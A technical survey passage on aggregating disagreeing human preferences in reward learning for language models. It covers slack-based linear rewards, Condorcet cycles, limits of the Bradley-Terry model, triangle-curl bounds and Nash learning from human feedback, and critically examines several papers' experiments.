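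Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that each annotator's ranking is linear. They give each response y a correction s(y), called slack, so that its reward is θ·φ(y) + s(y). In the example with responses at 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for the middle response put it first. A linear program minimizes the total slack, Σ|s(y)|, while keeping the preferred response in every majority or unanimous pair ahead by at least a margin η. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because larger weights could make the slack look artificially small. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but never a unanimous one.

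For m responses, the total slack needed is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, and Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that need at least half as much. If η is of order 1/m², the total therefore stays bounded as m grows. But the upper bound holds for any features, even poor ones, because slack alone can space the responses η apart with all the weights at zero. The total slack must therefore be well below this bound to be evidence that a linear reward is nearly adequate.

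The slack also doesn't help with new responses, because they have none. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty equal to λ times the total amount by which the linear part alone falls short of the margins. The developer then deploys only the linear part, which can violate the axioms even though the reward with slack satisfies them.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on deliberation. In that project, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 questions and represented each statement by 768 features from a pretrained text model. They also ran tests with compressed features. The table shows how often the fitted linear reward reversed a preference.

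| Features | All majority preferences: Bradley-Terry / slack method | Unanimous preferences only: Bradley-Terry / slack method |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% / 23.5% | 8.3% / 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% / 20.6% | 6.3% / 8.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% / 13.3% | 3.3% / 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% / 1.4% | 2.2% / 0.4% |

With all 768 features, total violations fall from 17.51% to 1.39%. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or a relative reduction of about 92%, though the paper describes it as a 16.12% reduction.

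Much of this gain may be overfitting, because the paper counts violations on the comparisons used for fitting. A ranking of four statements is correct if its three neighbouring pairs are in the right order, so 500 questions impose about 1,500 conditions, or just under two per feature. By Cover's result, a linear reward could usually fit that many coin-flip labels, though this is only a rough guide because neighbouring pairs share statements. The slack method's advantage also shrinks quickly with fewer features, to about two percentage points with 150.

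On 500 questions with 150 to 500 features, Bradley-Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the slack method did. This is probably because Bradley-Terry counts individual judgements, so a pair on which all five people agree affects the weights more than one that splits three to two. The penalty in the slack method treats both pairs alike. With 100 questions and 25 to 75 features, however, the slack method reversed slightly fewer.

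The comparison may also understate what Bradley-Terry can do, because its weights, too, had to lie between −1 and 1. This limit matters little to a method that requires margins of only 0.00001, but it can prevent Bradley-Terry from reaching the larger gaps that would lower its loss. Its optimizer also stopped after at most 100 iterations, so some violations could come from failed optimization.

### How often to expect such violations

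The theorems show that violations can occur, but not that they are common. In the deliberation data, about a quarter of the majority preferences were unanimous, and Bradley-Terry reversed between 2% and 15% of those, depending on the number of features and questions. These figures are the most direct evidence available of how common violations are, but they do not isolate the mechanism in the theorem. People's preferences about the statements may not be linear in the features, in which case class misspecification would also produce reversals. Five people who agree may also not represent everyone.

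In typical preference datasets, most pairs receive only one judgement, so nobody knows which preferences are unanimous. Halpern and colleagues consider perfect unanimity unlikely in practice, but they study it because a rule that ignores it disregards the strongest possible agreement. They also describe the linear model as a special case, since the features are often trained too. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the axiom is more relevant when a few written principles replace many annotators, because three principles yield a unanimous preference far more often than a thousand people do.

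None of these papers trains a language model on a reward that violates the axioms, so how the violations would affect its responses is unknown. Counting violations is also a crude measure of harm, because swapping two nearly equal responses counts as much as ranking a bad response above a good one. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) instead evaluates each rule by how far the response it chooses can fall short of the one with the greatest total benefit to annotators.

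When developers know that a preference is unanimous, a linear reward makes it easy to enforce. They can minimize the Bradley-Terry loss subject to the constraint that θ·z is at least some small margin, where z is the feature difference for that pair. Each constraint is linear in θ, so the problem remains convex. If every annotator's ranking is linear, some θ satisfies all the constraints. In the six-response example, ranking C′ above C in this way raises the average loss per comparison by less than 0.001.

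## Richer features and preferences that no score can fit

When annotators disagree, a more expressive reward can avoid some failures of linear rewards, such as reversing a preference that everyone shares. But for some disagreements, no reward that gives each response a single score can fit the preferences, however many features or weights it has.

### How consistent people form an inconsistent group

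Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, start from the Condorcet paradox, a classic problem in voting theory. Three groups of equal size rank three responses:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Even when each person's preferences are consistent, two thirds of people can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some score agrees with every majority exactly when there is no such cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

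The Bradley-Terry model requires more than agreement with majorities. The log-odds of each choice must equal a difference between two scores, and around any three responses these differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

In the example, each 2/3 majority has log-odds of log 2, so the observed sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, which no set of scores can produce.

The best compromise is to give all three responses the same score. If people compare the pairs equally often, setting the derivatives of the loss to zero makes the three gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) equal, and since they sum to zero, each must be zero. The model then predicts 50% where the true rate is 2/3. This costs

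(2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats

per comparison, relative to a predictor that knows the true rates. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.) Ranking A, B, C in that order would match two of the three majorities and predict 56% of individual choices correctly, but any such ranking has a higher loss than equal scores.

With equal scores, RLHF leaves the policy at the reference, but this outcome depends on balanced data. If people compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best scores are about 0.59 for A, 0.29 for C and 0 for B. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the reference odds of A over C by about 19. This shift toward A results from the developer's choice of comparisons, even though two thirds of people prefer C to A.

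### Splitting the loss between features and disagreement

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how the choice of features affects this problem. If two responses have identical features, the reward must give them the same score. Let p be the true share of people who prefer y to y', and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs with the same features as y and y'. For any reward computed from those features, the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

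excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(reward gap))].

The embedding loss, E[KL(p ‖ p̃)], measures the distinctions lost when features merge different responses. The agreement cost, E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(reward gap))], measures how badly the scores fit the preferences that remain after merging. The split is exact because the reward gap is constant within each group of merged pairs, so the agreement cost depends only on the group's average preference.

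Dong and colleagues illustrate it with the same cycle. Suppose each response has two yes-or-no features: whether it gives an example and whether it cites a source. A has only an example, B has only a source, and C has both. Using only the example feature merges A with C. B loses to A two thirds of the time and beats C two thirds of the time, so it wins exactly half the time against the merged pair. The averaged preferences no longer contain a cycle, and equal scores fit them perfectly.

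| Features | Embedding loss | Lowest agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Example and source | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Adding the source feature moves all of the loss from one column to the other, but the best reward, its predictions and the policy trained on it stay the same. Merging A with C hid the disagreement without resolving it.

### Experiments with an intermediate optimum

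Dong and colleagues argue that richer features reduce the embedding loss but expose more cycles, so an intermediate number of features can be best. They tested this on four datasets.

For the synthetic data, Dong and colleagues simulated several types of annotator, whose preferences combined a shared ranking, a cyclic component that varied by type, and noise. Each item had a random binary code, and keeping more digits of the code separated more items. The real data came from Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers), with features from a pretrained sentence encoder. At each level of detail, they fitted one score to each group of items with the same features.

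As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though for MT-Bench the paper says only that this may be the case. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of values.

### Whether extra features can make the best reward worse

If finer features keep every distinction the coarser ones made, as Dong and colleagues assume in their theory, these curves cannot mean that refining the features raises the lowest attainable loss on the whole population. Any reward on the coarse features is also available on the fine ones, because it can ignore the added detail. The agreement cost of the best reward may rise, but the embedding loss must then fall by at least as much.

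Their theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns a lower bound on the loss. The bound adds twice the mean squared difference between p and p̃ to a term that grows with the frequency of cycles. A lower bound can move differently from the quantity it bounds. In the example, adding the source feature reduces the bound from about 0.056 to 0.018 per comparison, while the true minimum stays at 0.057. (The version for DPO, in an appendix, multiplies the squared difference by 8 instead of 2. That must be a mistake, since with the example feature alone it would require a loss of at least 0.22.)

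If the groups for the real data are also nested, something other than the preferences must therefore produce the minimum in the curves. There are three possible causes.

The appendix describes fitting the scores to the full matrix of averaged preferences and mentions no held-out comparisons. If the same matrix is used for evaluation, overfitting cannot raise the measured loss, so estimation error, the usual reason for an intermediate optimum, would not explain this one.

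The theory also restricts the rewards so that no predicted win rate is more extreme than the averaged rate p̃ for that pair. Dong and colleagues call this restriction mild, but it can make finer features perform worse than coarser ones. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A and B tie. With separate features for all three, A and B must have equal scores because they tie, so neither can have a predicted win rate above 60% against C. The excess loss is 0.075 per comparison. Merging A and B raises the limit to 75% and lowers the excess loss to 0.042. Without the restriction, separate scores do best, with an excess loss of 0.031. The restriction could therefore make an intermediate level of feature detail optimal, but the description of the experiments does not mention any limit on the scores.

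That leaves optimization as the most likely explanation for the fitted rewards. Dong and colleagues used gradient descent with a decaying learning rate of 0.05 but do not report the number of steps. If the loss is an average over all pairs, each score's gradient shrinks as the number of groups grows, because each group appears in fewer comparisons. With 100 equal groups, the gradient is about 50 times smaller than with two. The same schedule would then stop further from the optimum on finer features, and the shortfall would be counted as agreement cost. The problem is convex, so running a solver to convergence at every dimension would test this explanation.

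The DPO evaluation involves no fitting. Dong and colleagues keep the policy fixed and average its implicit rewards within each group, so finer groups reveal more of that policy's own errors. A policy trained on the same comparisons might not make these errors, so the DPO curves don't show the best loss that DPO could reach. These errors are also a different problem from having a policy class that is too small for the true reward.

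An intermediate number of features may still be the right choice in practice, but for the textbook reason that fewer scores need less data.

Dong and colleagues also study repeated rounds of refitting the features and the reward and shifting the responses toward higher reward. They prove that this process can settle only where the reward is constant over the responses still in use, which they regard as degenerate. But a policy that always gives the single best response also meets this condition. Their update has no reference policy, and with the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy can remain stable under a reward that varies between responses. Still, the total loss rose in their ten-round simulation, so joint training does not guarantee improvement.

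### Measuring the part that no score can fit

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the inconsistency separately from the features. For any three responses, they add up the true log-odds around the triangle, as in the sum of 3 log 2 above. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random prompts and triples. They prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for some score, apart from cases with probability zero. The proof assumes that no preference is certain, because certainty would make the log-odds infinite.

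The triangle-curl can be positive even when preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example, people preferred A to B and B to C 70% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. All three majorities fit the ranking A, B, C, yet the sum around the triangle is about 1.29. The best scores incur about 0.021 nats of extra log loss per comparison, over a third of the extra loss for the 2/3 cycle.

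To find the closest score, Wills and colleagues average each response's log-odds against random alternatives. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the log-odds leaves the part that no score can represent, and its mean square is one third of the triangle-curl. A class that contains the closest score can reduce the excess loss to at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If all true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, no score in the class can reduce it below δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. For the 2/3 cycle, the upper bound is about 0.060 and the lower bound about 0.027 per comparison of two different responses, and the true minimum is 0.057.

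Their bound for a trained network also separates the four sources of error that affect preference learning. With high probability, the excess loss is at most the sum of these terms:

| Source of error | Term in the bound | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Class misspecification | Distance from the closest score to the network class | A deeper or wider network |
| Structural misspecification | Triangle-curl divided by 24 | Nothing, as long as the model is a score |
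| Estimation error | A measure of the network's complexity, plus a term proportional to 1/√n | More comparisons |
| Failed optimization | Distance from the best fit to the sample | Better training |

The class misspecification term is very pessimistic for language models because it shrinks extremely slowly when the input has many dimensions. With 4,096 features and the smoothest rewards the theorem covers, halving the term would require multiplying the product of depth and width by 2^1024. The theorem shows that adding capacity can remove this error in principle, but it doesn't give a practical network size.

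As with IPO, accurate predictions about pairs constrain only the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so these bounds don't guarantee better text. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from real data to future work.

Developers can also construct data that always fit a score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley-Terry score exists whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate distributions. The score is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)), where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses y to prompt x. For example, a developer might pair each answer from a strong model with one from a weak model and always label the strong model's answer as better. The triangle-curl is then zero by design, but the score measures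 how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to give an answer, which may have little to do with what people would choose.

### How often real preferences depart from a score

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, assuming at least three people each draw a ranking at random, either uniformly or from the Luce model. In the Luce model, a person picks the top response with probability proportional to its positive weight, then picks each later one the same way from those remaining. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of having no cycle falls exponentially with the number of responses. Even with three responses, about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings are cyclic.

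The cycles in this theorem come from asking a limited number of people. In the Luce model, a random person ranks y above y' with probability λ/(λ + λ'), where λ and λ' are the weights of the two responses. This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores log λ and log λ', so with unlimited people a score would fit the preferences perfectly. The cycles are real if the aim is to satisfy the particular panel that was asked, but they are estimation error if the panel is a sample from a larger population. The theorem counts a single cycle among many responses as a failure, even if every majority in it is narrow.

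Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models, provide better evidence. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million of these votes and found that when two models are closely related, the stronger one wins more often than their scores predict. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its contests with Llama 3 8B, excluding ties, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. For different versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted. A likely reason is that people judge similar answers on the few details that differ.

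The departure is statistically clear but small. For the two Llama models, the difference in log-odds is about 0.19, compared with a sum of 2.08 for the 2/3 cycle. The departure is mostly a matter of scale rather than direction, and correcting for it barely changes the leaderboard order.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also finds that Chatbot Arena votes contain a component that no score can represent and that exceeds sampling noise, but proposes a different cause, limited attention. People may choose almost at random because two answers are equally good or because an important flaw is hard to notice, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small reward gap. A change in attention that was equal for all pairs would only rescale the scores, but if attention varies between pairs, the sums around triangles are no longer zero. Bakshi and colleagues object that this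 account predicts weaker preferences between answers that are hard to tell apart, whereas they found stronger preferences between near-copies.

Both analyses score whole language models across many prompts. A reward model scores individual responses to one prompt, so the effect could differ in size. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that the effect is relevant to reward models.

A single judge can be inconsistent too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested whether language models that judge long answers contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. GPT-4o did so in 4.7% of the tests, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. Random errors on close pairs can also cause these contradictions, so the rates do not measure how many would remain if the judgements were repeated.

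### Modelling pairs instead of single responses

The alternative is to give up the single score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a general preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers one to the other. This model can represent the 2/3 cycle exactly. Since responses no longer have scores to maximize, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the 2/3 cycle without a KL penalty, this policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

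The equilibrium also changes gradually when opinions shift. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three types of people again produce a 2/3 cycle. The policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry score always gives one response if one type is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives another if that type becomes slightly more common. In both cases, the equilibrium still gives each response about a third of the time.

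Giving up the score does not have to mean giving up convexity. With fixed features, one can model the log-odds of y over y' as

θ·(φ(y) − φ(y')) + φ(y)ᵀ A φ(y'),

where A is a matrix that changes sign when transposed, so that swapping the responses reverses the preference. The formula is linear in θ and in the entries of A, so the logistic loss is still convex. In the example with two yes-or-no features, A has a single free entry, a in its upper right corner. Setting θ = (2 log 2, −2 log 2) and a = −3 log 2 gives log-odds of log 2 for all three majorities, and the excess loss falls from 0.057 to zero. The source feature, which was useless to a score, is now essential, because with one feature A can only be zero. The drawback is size. With 4,096 features, A has about 8.4 million free entries, so estimation error becomes a serious concern.

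In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar sum of a score and a cyclic part, but they also train the features, which makes the problem nonconvex. They keep the score because an earlier general preference model, which has only the cyclic part and a fixed number of dimensions, cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Their method improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 1.23% when built on Gemma 2B.

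There is still little evidence that such models help with real preferences. To test the earlier model, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles from UltraFeedback ratings by switching criteria between pairs, for example from honesty to helpfulness. This shows that the model can fit a cycle, but it doesn't show that pooled human judgements contain many of them. Bakshi and colleagues found that general preference models predicted new Chatbot Arena votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry scores did.

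Even a perfect preference model would not remove the conflict between the three groups. If a policy always gives the same response, two thirds of people will prefer a particular alternative. Mixing the three responses equally reduces that share to half, and no policy can reduce it further.
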